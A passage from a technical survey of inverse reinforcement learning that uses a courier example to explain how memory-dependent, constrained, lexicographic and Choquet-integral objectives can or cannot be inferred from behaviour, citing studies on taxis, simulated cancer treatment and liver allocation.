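The courier switches to the new route. The positive weights favour the fast and careful routes, and the negative weights favour the middle one. The free-form reward keeps its old value for the middle route and has none for the new one.

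### Choices that depend on past gains

Now suppose the original three routes are available and the courier makes two deliveries a day. He wants the lower of the day's two totals to be as high as possible. The table shows that lower total for each pair of routes:

| First delivery | Then fast | Then middle | Then careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Careful | 10 | 4 | 0 |

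If he chooses perfectly, the courier no longer takes the middle route. He takes the fast route once and the careful route once, in either order. Suppose he starts with each equally often, and an observer records the state only as "second delivery". The observer sees an even split between fast and careful, and infers that the two routes have equal rewards. Given those rewards, the observer would expect him to take the same route twice on half of all days, but he never does.

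Under an ordinary reward, the value of an action depends only on the present state, so neither a perfect agent nor a logit agent has any reason to consider past gains. If past gains predict choices in the same recorded state, either the objective is not an ordinary reward on those states or the observer has missed something else. Peng and colleagues describe an agent that wants the product of two totals to be high and can still gain either (1,1) or (10,0). If it has nothing yet, (1,1) is better, because the products are 1 and 0. If it already has (0,10), then (10,0) is better, because the totals would be (1,11) or (10,10), with products of 11 and 100.

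Such a pattern could also arise because the courier is tired after a fast delivery, or because the data combine couriers with different tastes. The direction of the effect can help distinguish these explanations. If tastes differ, a fast delivery is more likely to follow another fast one, whereas a courier whose objective is the minimum or the product has reason to make up for whichever total is lower. But tiredness can look like compensation, and past gains can also matter under a curved utility of a single return.

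A courier whose choices show no pattern may still not be using a weighted sum. A courier who cares about the minimum within each delivery has an ordinary reward and can ignore the past. Skalse and Abate's intuition for their theorem is that a maximin agent's best action may depend on what it has already gained. That is true of the courier above, who cares about each day's totals. But a courier who cares about the minimum of the expected totals can also ignore the past, because tossing a coin for each delivery is as good as deliberately alternating.

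### Adding memory to the state

Peng and colleagues extend the Bellman equation to cover agents like the courier who cares about each day's totals. They add two things to the state: the gains so far in each component, g, and the number of steps left, t. Without discounting, their equation is

V(s, g, 0) = W(g)
V(s, g, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, g + r(s, a), t − 1)]

where W is the combination rule and r(s, a) lists the component rewards. After a fast first delivery, the courier's V is the largest of 0, 4 and 10. After a middle one it is the largest of 4, 8 and 4. Starting with the fast route is therefore worth 10, and starting with the middle route is worth 8.

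The final total depends on the past only through the gains so far, so the state doesn't need to include their order. Once the state includes g and t, the objective becomes an ordinary reward of W(g) at the end of the day, and standard inverse methods apply.

If the observer also assumes that the courier gets no reward before the end of the day, his last choice gives direct information about W. Under logit choice with σ = 4, a courier who has just made a fast delivery takes the careful route 77% of the time, the middle route 17% and the fast route 6%. Converting these rates to log-odds and multiplying by 4 shows that a total of (10,10) is worth 6 more than (14,4), which is worth 4 more than (20,0). These differences match the differences in total safety, so the courier seems to care only about safety. After a careful first delivery, he seems to care only about speed, so an observer needs both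 sets of choices to discover the minimum rule.

This repair works only if the observer knows the components, because the observer has to add up the gains in each one. Otherwise, the state would have to include the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

Even when the components are known, the enlarged state space can be very large. Peng and colleagues round the gains to multiples of α to keep their number finite. With T steps and d components, this gives about (T/α)^d combinations of gains. For 100 steps and rounding to whole units, that is about 10,000 combinations for two components and 10 billion for five. Their planning time grows in proportion to this number. An inverse method would also need enough data to cover the relevant combinations, many of which may never occur. Their guarantee that the resulting policy is close to optimal requires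 W to be continuous, so it doesn't apply when W counts the goals that reach a threshold.

Peng and colleagues tested their planning method in a simulated taxi environment, where each queue of passengers was a separate component. A policy trained on an equally weighted sum scored zero on both the geometric mean and the minimum with two, three, four and five queues. With two queues, the method with memory scored 7.6 on the geometric mean and 3.0 on the minimum. A simpler policy that switched between queues at fixed intervals did better on the minimum, scoring 4.1.

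### How a wrong behavioural model affects the inferred reward

An observer who assumes an ordinary reward when the demonstrator has a different kind of objective is using the wrong behavioural model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also measures how large the error in the inferred reward can be, using a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

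An observer who assumes logit choice keeps the error in the inferred reward below a chosen limit if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as a logit agent would with some reward within that distance of the true one. If the observer is wrong only about the amount of noise, the error is zero, because changing the noise has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Other small mistakes can be much worse. If one courier values a fast delivery 0.01 more than a slow one, and another values it 0.01 less, they have opposite preferences but choose the fast delivery 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate use this kind of near-indifference to prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a small error in the reward from a small error in the policy. They also prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small,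 can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. As before, this is because behaviour does not limit the size of rewards that cancel out.

These are worst cases, and a demonstrator with strong preferences may be much easier to understand. Considering only rewards of a certain overall size would not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without changing behaviour. Skalse (2025) suggests that it may help to consider only simple rewards, or only rewards that are zero almost everywhere, if the true reward is likely to be one of them.

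Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a demonstrator who differs only slightly from the assumed model but leads the observer to a very wrong reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

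expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model.

They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c reflects how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, they found that small errors in the behavioural model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, including when the demonstrations came from people.

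Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

Both analyses assume that the demonstrator has a true reward that can be compared with the inferred one. A courier who cares about the minimum of the day's totals has no such reward unless the state includes those totals. He does have one on a day with a single delivery, but the bound then guarantees little because the behavioural model is far from correct. With the weights of ½, the model predicts that he takes the middle route 16% of the time, but he takes it 96% of the time.

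Choosing the model that predicts best can also miss one of the agent's goals. Suppose a courier follows the minimum rule, but 99 of his 100 choices are the same as if he cared only about speed. A model with speed alone predicts 99 of them correctly. A model with the right rule but slightly inaccurate measurements of safety might predict only 98, and would be rejected even though it correctly includes safety as a goal.

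### When a single reward is good enough

A reward with the wrong structure can still help predict the same choices in the same environment. For example, the free-form reward for the three routes predicts the agent's choices perfectly until the routes change.

Weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front when policies can randomise and the rule acts on expected returns. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that they may miss part of the front if policies must be deterministic. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that maximising the smallest expected return is equivalent to a weighted-sum problem with suitably chosen weights. For the three routes, those weights are ½ and ½. The best weighted sum is 5, and tossing a coin between the fast and careful routes gives expected returns of (5,5), whose minimum is also 5.

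But always taking the fast route is also worth 5 under the same weights, although its minimum is 0. The weights are therefore consistent with the coin toss but do not predict it. Skalse and Abate show that if a mixture of actions is optimal, then so is each action in the mixture, so no ordinary reward can make the coin toss the only best policy.

A weighted sum can also work as a local approximation if the combination rule is smooth and the options are similar. Suppose a courier multiplies his returns in speed and safety, and every option is within 1 of (10,10) on both. If a and b are the differences from 10, then

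(10 + a)(10 + b) = 100 + 10a + 10b + ab.

Leaving out ab gives a weighted sum with equal weights, which is wrong by at most 1. An assistant that chose the option with the highest weighted sum would therefore lose at most 2 on options worth about 100. Halving the range of the options would divide that maximum by four.

When the objective is the minimum of safety and speed, and safety is always lower, a weight of 1 on safety and 0 on speed is exactly right. Near a tie between the two, the error of a linear approximation shrinks only in proportion to the differences between the options. With equal weights, for example, (11, 9) scores the same as (10, 10), but its minimum is 1 lower. Halving the differences halves this error to 0.5.

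Peng and colleagues' taxi experiments include an objective that is close to a sum, a generalised mean with an exponent of 0.9. On it, the policy trained on equal weights scored 76% to 86% as high as the method with memory. Some of the gap may come from the training, because the method with memory had a model of the environment and the other policy was trained by trial and error. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose in general by using an ordinary reward to approximate a non-linear objective.

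The weights in a local approximation depend on where the observer estimates them. For the courier who multiplies, speed and safety have equal weights near (10,10), but near (10,2) safety's weight is five times as large as speed's. An observer who used the weights from (10,10) near (10,2) would undervalue safety. An observer who estimated the weights at both points would see that no fixed weighted sum of speed and safety is correct, but a sum of their logarithms would produce the same change in relative weights.

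## Can a constraint or a strict priority be told apart from a large weight?

A courier who seldom takes the fast, dangerous road may be obeying a limit, putting safety before everything else, or giving safety a large weight. All three explanations can fit every observed choice and still predict different behaviour when the pay, the rules or the roads change.

### A limit and a penalty that look the same

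Suppose a courier follows logit choice with σ = 1. A fast delivery has a reward of 1 and a slow one has a reward of 0, so with no restrictions he would deliver fast 73% of the time. His employer allows fast deliveries at most half the time, and he delivers fast exactly 50% of the time. A second courier has no such limit, but he worries about each fast delivery, which lowers its reward by 1. Fast and slow deliveries then both have a reward of 0, so he also delivers fast 50% of the time.

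The two couriers respond differently when the reward for fast deliveries changes:

| Reward for a fast delivery | Neither limit nor penalty | Limit of 50% | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 73% |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a match like the one in the third row is always possible. Their agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for randomness, and must keep its expected costs within given limits. In any one environment, it behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward

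r(s, a) − ξ·c(s, a),

where c is the cost and the multiplier ξ is zero or positive. With several limits, each has its own multiplier. The theorem assumes that some policy meets all the limits with room to spare, and that the bonus is curved enough to leave only one best policy (the technical term is "strictly convex regularisation"). Logit choice meets the second condition. The proof has three steps:

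1. Let b be the limit on the expected cost. For some ξ, the constrained agent's policy also maximises return + bonus + ξ·(b − expected cost) over all policies, including those that break the limit. This is a standard result about constrained optimisation.
2. The term ξ·b is the same for every policy, so dropping it changes nothing. What remains is the objective of an unconstrained agent with the reward r − ξc.
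3. That objective has only one best policy, so the unconstrained agent must choose the same policy as the constrained one.

The multiplier adjusts until the agent just stays within the limit. For the first courier, it is 1 when a fast delivery has a reward of 1, and 2 when the reward is 2. The second courier's penalty stays at 1, so his behaviour changes when the reward rises.

A constraint is easier to detect in a perfect agent. If a fast delivery has a reward of 1 and the limit is 75%, a perfect courier delivers fast exactly 75% of the time. As with the coin toss earlier, no ordinary reward can make this mixture the only best policy. A penalty of exactly 1 per fast delivery would make him indifferent between all rates, including those that break the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a case like this to show why their theorem needs the bonus for randomness.

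Raising the reward rules out a fixed penalty for each fast delivery, but not every finite trade-off. A third courier might not mind fast deliveries until they exceed half of the total, and then incur a penalty of 5 times the excess share. His share of fast deliveries stays at 50% as the reward rises from 0 to 5, and reaches 73% at a reward of 6. An experimenter who stopped at a reward of 4 could not distinguish him from the courier with a limit.

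### What a known limit hides

Suppose the observer knows the employer's limit and wants to learn the reward. If the courier delivers fast 50% of the time, the observer can conclude only that the reward for a fast delivery is at least 0, because any higher reward would also leave him at the limit. If he delivered fast 40% of the time, the limit would not be affecting his choices, and the observer could calculate the reward exactly as ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.

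If a logit agent faced no limits, its behaviour would determine its reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this is no longer true once a limit binds. In general, the rewards that fit a constrained agent are those that would fit the same behaviour in an unconstrained one, plus any non-negative multiple of the cost of each limit the agent has reached.

The extra ambiguity matters when conditions change. They prove that the inferred reward is certain to predict behaviour under every possible limit, and under all small changes to the transition probabilities, if and only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. The "only if" part follows from the case where the limits are too loose to affect behaviour. Two rewards then produce the same logit behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping in that environment. However small the permitted changes, they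 include two environments whose only shared shaping is the addition of a constant. A reward that predicts correctly in both must therefore equal the true reward up to a constant.

An observer can meet this requirement by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of suitable known features. Let the columns of Φ list the features, let those of S list the possible patterns of potential shaping, and let those of C list the costs. The reward is fully determined if

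rank [Φ, S, C] = rank Φ + rank [S, C],

which means that shaping and costs together cannot imitate any non-zero combination of the features.

For example, suppose the courier makes a single choice among three roads with speeds 4, 2 and 1, and the 50% limit applies only to the fastest. The reward is w times speed. With no later states, shaping can only add the same constant to all three roads, and the cost applies only to the first. The condition holds because speed differs between the second and third roads, while shaping and the cost cannot create a difference between them. If w = 1, the courier takes the three roads 50%, 37% and 13% of the time. The observer can recover w = 1 from the log-odds between the last two, and then calculate that without the limit the courier would take the fastest road 84% of the time. If the only feature were "is this the fastest road?", it would coincide with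 the cost and the condition would fail.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with two rewarding cells and limits on the time spent in two regions. They gave each method the demonstrator's exact behaviour, then removed the limits and compared the behaviour predicted from each inferred reward with what the demonstrator would do. The error in the table is the sum, over every action in every cell, of the absolute difference between the two shares of discounted time. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap.

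| Method | Error with the original limits | Error after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the limits, rewards only at the edge of the grid | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Includes the limits, rewards anywhere | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards only at the edge | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Only the edge rewards satisfy the rank condition. The method in the last row fitted the original behaviour closely by treating the limits as part of the reward, but it made the worst predictions once the limits were removed. The test favours the first two methods, because they were given exactly which cells the limits covered and how strict the limits were.

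### Inferring the constraint

An observer often knows an agent's task but not the constraints it follows. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers these implicit constraints from demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents an early method, which assumes the environment and reward are known and searches for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely.

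Suppose a courier could take any of four equally good roads, and all ten of his observed trips use the first two. If no road is forbidden, each trip has probability 1/4. Forbidding the third road raises this to 1/3, which makes the ten trips about 18 times as likely. Forbidding the fourth as well raises it to 1/2, which makes them 1,024 times as likely as with no prohibition. If the fourth road were so bad that he would take it only 1% of the time when allowed, forbidding it alone would make the trips only about 1.1 times as likely. The evidence for a prohibition therefore depends on how attractive the unused option was.

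But forbidding an option the demonstrator never used doesn't make the data less likely, so a method of this kind needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Malik and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states in 2021, representing the constraint with a neural network. They also assume the reward is known. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* makes the same assumption, but it infers limits that the demonstrator respects on average over an episode instead of absolute prohibitions.

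In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer constraints from the paths a demonstrator did not take. They assume that the dynamics and the cost function of each task are known, and treat any lower-cost path than a safe demonstration as unsafe. Suppose a courier takes a 15-minute route when a 10-minute route over a bridge and through a park is available. If he minimises time subject to some prohibitions, the bridge, the park or both must be off limits. If he crosses the bridge on another errand, the park must be off limits.

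Without the assumption of an absolute prohibition, the same observations show only that he would rather lose five minutes than enter the park. The difficulty remains when his choices are noisy. Under logit choice with σ = 1, an observer who sees 1,000 trips and no visits to the park can conclude with 95% confidence that the park is worth at least 5.8 less than the alternative. After 10,000 such trips the bound is still only 8.1, and no number of trips would make it infinite.

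### Learning from several tasks

A demonstrator doing a single task leaves most of the environment unvisited, so methods that forbid whatever the demonstrator did not do can be far too strict. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use several tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint, such as a household robot having to avoid breaking plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They assume that the reward of each task is known and that the true constraint belongs to a known class of candidates.

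Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for each task under the current constraint and changing the constraint to penalise whatever these policies do more than the demonstrators did. Each task has its own multiplier, which helps distinguish a limit from a penalty. If the courier delivers fast half the time both when the reward is 1 and when it is 2, a shared limit explains both observations with multipliers of 1 and 2, but no single fixed penalty can explain both. Kim and colleagues point out that this is why applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the pooled data is not enough.

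They also give a condition for identifying the constraint. Each task must give the demonstrator a reason to go right up to the limit, so that its policy marks one point on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies. To determine the boundary, they require as many distinct points as there are state-action pairs, which would be 144 for a grid of 36 cells and four actions. Even the complete boundary does not determine the scale of the cost function or rule out changes to the function that leave every policy's total cost the same, such as some kinds of potential shaping.

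Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious. They prove that, if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, a constraint learned from enough tasks will yield policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators'. The guarantee does not cover a new task that gives the agent a reason to go somewhere the old tasks never did.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. From only one of the ten tasks, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

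In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need the rewards. Expected costs are linear, so any random mixture of safe policies is also safe. If one demonstrator delivers fast 30% of the time and another 50%, an assistant can safely choose any rate in between. Kim and colleagues object that an assistant restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

### Is a special method necessary?

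Learning a constraint usually involves nested searches for the cost, its multiplier and the best policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the search for the multiplier is often unnecessary. Doubling the cost has the same effect as doubling the multiplier, so if the candidate costs include every positive multiple of each candidate, the search for the cost also covers the multiplier. An observer who knows the task reward can then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find the penalty to subtract from it.

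Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. With a few changes to stabilise learning, the simpler approach collected more reward before the first violation than Malik and colleagues' method, and broke the constraint less often on most measures. However, results varied a lot between runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the policies, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler one is always better.

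The equivalence between a limit and a penalty holds for one known reward at a time, so separate multipliers are still needed. To use the learned cost as a constraint on a new task, one must find a new multiplier, as Hugessen and colleagues say. If the reward rises to 2, someone who kept the old penalty would predict that the courier delivers fast 73% of the time, although the limit keeps him at 50%.

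### When the demonstrators also have different weights

Shah and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is known. Their method, published in May 2026, is given the environment, the relevant features and the number of types of demonstrator. It must infer each type's weights, which paths belong to which type, and the prohibitions the types share. It alternates between assigning paths to types, adjusting the weights, and forbidding another unvisited state if that makes the paths sufficiently more likely.

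The threshold for "sufficiently" determines whether the program treats an avoided state as forbidden or merely disliked. Shah and colleagues warn that if it is too low, the program will mistake disliked tiles for walls, and if it is too high, the program will miss real walls. In the grid test described earlier, the program forbade the water and also gave it a negative weight for both types of walker. Either would explain why nobody stepped in it. Once the water is forbidden, its weight affects no permitted path, so the data cannot determine that weight.

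On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single known reward. But modelling different types of walker seems to explain little of the improvement. The error averaged 0.0267 over 50 data sets with one set of weights and 0.0233 with two sets of weights, and the standard deviations were above 0.03 in both cases.

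### Inferring a priority order

A constraint can be a special case of a strict priority, in which satisfying the constraint comes first and everything else comes second. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) infer priority orders from comparisons between pairs of options in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. Earlier methods took the relevant attributes as given and learned only their order. This method also learns the components, although the analyst must choose how many there are and the general form of each.

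In their model, a demonstrator ignores small differences. Let d be the first option's advantage over the second on some component, ε the smallest difference that counts, and α the consistency of the demonstrator's judgements. Then

P(better on this component) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d − ε)))
P(worse on this component) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(−d − ε)))

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The second component matters only if there is a tie on the first:

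P(first option preferred) = P(better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(better on 2).

With a single component and ε = 0, this is ordinary logit choice.

The thresholds allow preferences to go round in a circle. Suppose a courier puts safety first but ignores differences in safety of less than 1. This example uses the same differences as one given by Hüyük and colleagues:

| Trip | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
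| A | 1.4 | 4 |
| B | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 2.6 | 0 |

A and B differ by only 0.6 in safety, so he prefers A, which is faster. For the same reason he prefers B to C. But C is safer than A by 1.2, which is enough to count, so he prefers C to A. If each trip had a single value, A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

Hüyük and colleagues say that each of these preferences has a probability above one half when α and ε equal 1 for both components. Their formula gives 48% for A over B, 42% for B over A, and no preference in the remaining 10%. The probability of preferring A exceeds one half only if the ties are split evenly.

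Circular preferences rule out any single reward for each trip, but they do not establish strict priority. Another courier might compare two trips by adding the difference in speed to four times the cube of the difference in safety. A then beats B by 2 − 4 × 0.6³, or about 1.1, and B beats C by the same amount, but C beats A by 4 × 1.2³ − 4, or about 2.9. This courier has the same circular preferences, although a large enough gain in speed can always make up for a loss of safety.

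Without a circle, whether a strict priority can be told apart from a large weight depends on how extreme the observed choices are. On the nine trips with levels of 1, 2 and 4, a perfect courier with any weight above 3 on safety, such as the weight of 10 used earlier, makes the same choices as one who gives safety strict priority. With noise, the two can differ when the trade-off is close. For example, if σ = 1, a logit courier with a weight of 4 on safety chooses speed 1 and safety 2 over speed 4 and safety 1 only 73% of the time.

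Strict priority also makes the less important goals hard to detect, because each one affects a choice only when the options tie on every goal above it. Hüyük and colleagues simulated an agent with ten ranked goals and generated 10,000 comparisons. Their predictions stopped improving after they had fitted seven goals.

### The simulated cancer study

Hüyük and colleagues first tested their method on simulated cancer patients, whose treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the white-blood-cell count. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average count at 5 or more, and their second was to make the tumour as small as possible. Hüyük and colleagues gave the method 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment and tested how well it predicted 1,000 more.

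It was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a single reward fitted to the same comparisons and 88.1% for a single reward fitted to the treatments themselves. Over five repetitions, the first figure varied by 2.7 percentage points and the other two by less than 1. Simulated experts preferred treatment policies trained on the inferred priorities to the doctors' own 71.5% of the time, compared with about 66% for policies trained on either single reward and 75% for the best possible policy.

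The comparisons came from the same kind of model that the method fits, which gave the method an advantage. The two single rewards were also at a disadvantage because they were weighted sums of average tumour size and average white-cell count, whereas the components in the lexicographic model could level off above a threshold, as the experts' concern for white cells did. The study did not test a single reward that put a large weight on the white-cell count up to 5 and none beyond it, so some of the 3.3-point gap may come from the threshold rather than the priority.

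In a second simulation, the experts used a weighted sum. The lexicographic method was right 96.9% of the time and the single-reward method 97.0%, so the extra flexibility barely reduced accuracy. The lexicographic method can therefore predict well even when the demonstrator has no strict priorities.

### Who gets the liver?

The second study used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. For each available organ, Hüyük and colleagues compared the patient who received it with the other patients waiting. This gave 2,450,718 comparisons from 3,942 organs and 4,070 patients. The researchers measured benefit by how many days a transplant would add to a patient's life, and need by how few days the patient would survive without one. Both were estimates from statistical models.

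The single reward they fitted was

0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need,

so one day of need counts as much as 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences. The lexicographic model had these components:

first: 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944
second: 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

Need comes first, with a threshold of about 64 days (0.8944 / 0.0139). Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

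Their own estimates are less absolute. The first component still gives benefit a small weight, which their fitting procedure could bring close to zero but never to zero. When one patient's need is greater by 100 days, an extra benefit of about 5,000 days for the other patient would bring the difference back within the threshold. The weight of 0.0001 is rounded, so this figure is rough, but it is finite. The model is also noisy. "Outweigh" here means that the patient with more to gain becomes the likelier choice, and that patient can still win fairly often:

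| Extra need of the first patient | Extra benefit for the second | Second preferred, single reward | Second preferred, lexicographic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 200 days | 79% | 62% |
| 100 days | 200 days | 59% | 38% |
| 200 days | 1,000 days | 99.7% | 14% |

The data do not exclude a steep but finite trade-off. The two models disagree most in cases like the last row, but Hüyük and colleagues do not report which predicts the liver decisions better. Even if the lexicographic model did, it would have outperformed only a constant-rate trade-off, not one that grows steeper as the difference in need increases, like the courier's cubes. There is also less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests, because each organ's single allocation produces about 620 of them.

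The priority may not belong to any one person either. Hüyük and colleagues explain that the American system offers each liver to patients according to how ill they are, and that doctors can then turn it down in the hope of a more beneficial match. The allocations produced by a need-based rule and doctors who care about benefit would look like those of a single decision-maker who puts need first. An observer would need the record of refused offers as well as the final allocations to distinguish the two.

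## Can synergy between goals and attitudes to risk be measured from behaviour?

An observer who assumes the general form of a combination rule only has to find its parameters. One such form, the Choquet integral, has parameters for how far goals reinforce or duplicate each other. Another, a utility function applied to the total return, describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

### A weight for every set of goals

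A weighted sum gives each goal a weight. The Choquet integral also gives a weight to every set of goals, so speed and safety together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (Angilella, Corrente and Greco, 2018) gives the example of someone buying a sports car. Top speed and acceleration are partly redundant, because fast cars usually accelerate well. Top speed and a low price reinforce each other, because a cheap, fast car is especially attractive.

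The technical term for the full list of weights, μ, is a capacity. The empty set has weight 0, the set of all goals has weight 1, and adding a goal to a set never lowers its weight. To value an option, we sort its scores from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and calculate

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·μ(all goals except the lowest) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·μ(the highest goal alone).

With two goals, this rule takes the lower score and adds the gap between the scores multiplied by the weight of the goal that scores higher. Suppose speed and safety each have a weight of 0.2, and together they have a weight of 1. The trip (4,1) is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and (2,2) is worth 2, so the courier prefers the balanced trip. The rule gives the minimum of the two scores if both individual weights are 0, the average if both are 0.5, and the maximum if both are 1.

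Two indices summarise a capacity. The Shapley value measures a goal's importance by how much weight it adds to a set, averaged over the orders in which the goals could join. Speed adds 0.2 on its own and 0.8 when it joins safety, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The interaction index is the joint weight of two goals minus their separate weights, here 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. It runs from −1 for the maximum to 1 for the minimum. It is positive when the goals reinforce each other and negative when they are redundant. With n goals, both indices average over the sets T of other goals:

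φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [μ(T + i) − μ(T)]
I(i, j) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [μ(T + i + j) − μ(T + i) − μ(T + j) + μ(T)]

### Which trips reveal the weights

There are 2ⁿ sets of n goals, and we already know the weights of the empty set and the full set, so 2ⁿ − 2 weights remain. For ten goals, that is 1,022. Angilella and her co-authors therefore assume that only pairs interact. The value of an option is then

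Σ mᵢ·xᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼ·min(xᵢ, xⱼ),

which has one coefficient for each goal and one for each pair. Ten goals have 45 pairs, which makes 55 coefficients. Because the coefficients must sum to 1, only 54 are free.

The number of observations is not all that matters. Suppose every trip in the data scores higher on speed than on safety. Each trip is then worth

safety + 0.2 × (speed − safety) = 0.2 × speed + 0.8 × safety,

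which is a weighted sum. The individual weight of safety never enters. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the interaction index could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, and the observer would not know even its sign. Trips that score higher on safety are worth 0.8 × speed + 0.2 × safety. Only an observer who sees both kinds of trip can discover that the weights switch.

With ten goals, a single ordering of the scores involves only nine of the 1,022 unknown weights. Only one of those nine belongs to a set of five goals, and there are 252 such sets, so finding every weight requires data with at least 252 different orderings. If only pairs interact, there are 54 unknowns. Each ordering still gives at most nine numbers, so finding all 54 takes at least six orderings.

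A few choices can be informative once the data cover the right orderings. If a courier prefers (2,2) to (4,1), then 2 > 1 + 3μ(speed), so the weight of speed is below ⅓. If he also prefers (2,2) to (1,4), the weight of safety is below ⅓ and the interaction index must be above ⅓. Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, explains that when the scores are known, each preference gives a linear constraint like these, so a computer can search efficiently for weights that fit.

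*Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (Pelissari and Duarte, 2020) gives an invented example in which a dean accepts, waitlists or rejects five students based on their marks in mathematics and statistics. The dean considers the subjects equally important but partly redundant, which leaves one unknown parameter, an interaction index between −1 and 0. The program repeatedly drew the index, the marks and the cut-offs at random, since all three were uncertain, and produced 40 different sets of decisions. The most common set came up in 18% of draws, and the index averaged −0.46 across those draws. Among the five most common sets, the average index ranged from −0.34 to −0.62.

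An observer could use these results to infer the index from the dean's decisions. The fifth student averaged 8.3 in mathematics and 4.7 in statistics, and the cut-off for acceptance was between 7.5 and 8. With an index of I, the student's overall score is 6.5 − 1.8 × I, which reaches 7.5 only if I is about −0.56 or lower. Accepting this student therefore suggests strong redundancy, and the set of decisions that accepted the student had an average index of −0.62. But the dean supplied the sign of the index, so it was not inferred from the decisions. An index drawn uniformly between −1 and 0 also has an average of −0.5 before any decisions are observed, about the same as the average for the most common set of decisions, so observing that set would barely change the estimate.

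### When the scales are also unknown

These calculations assume that a speed of 2 is as good as a safety of 2. For the car buyer, the equivalent is to know whether a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour is as valuable as a price of €35,000. The answer affects the interaction index. Here is how the multiplying courier from earlier ranks the nine trips, with two Choquet integrals that rank them in the same way:

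| Trip | Product | Choquet integral of the raw levels, individual weights ⅓ | Choquet integral of the base-2 logarithms, individual weights ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2,1) or (1,2) | 2 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| (2,2), (4,1) or (1,4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (4,2) or (2,4) | 8 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| (4,4) | 16 | 4 | 2 |

An observer will find an interaction index of ⅓ if they score the trips by their raw levels, and zero if they use logarithms.

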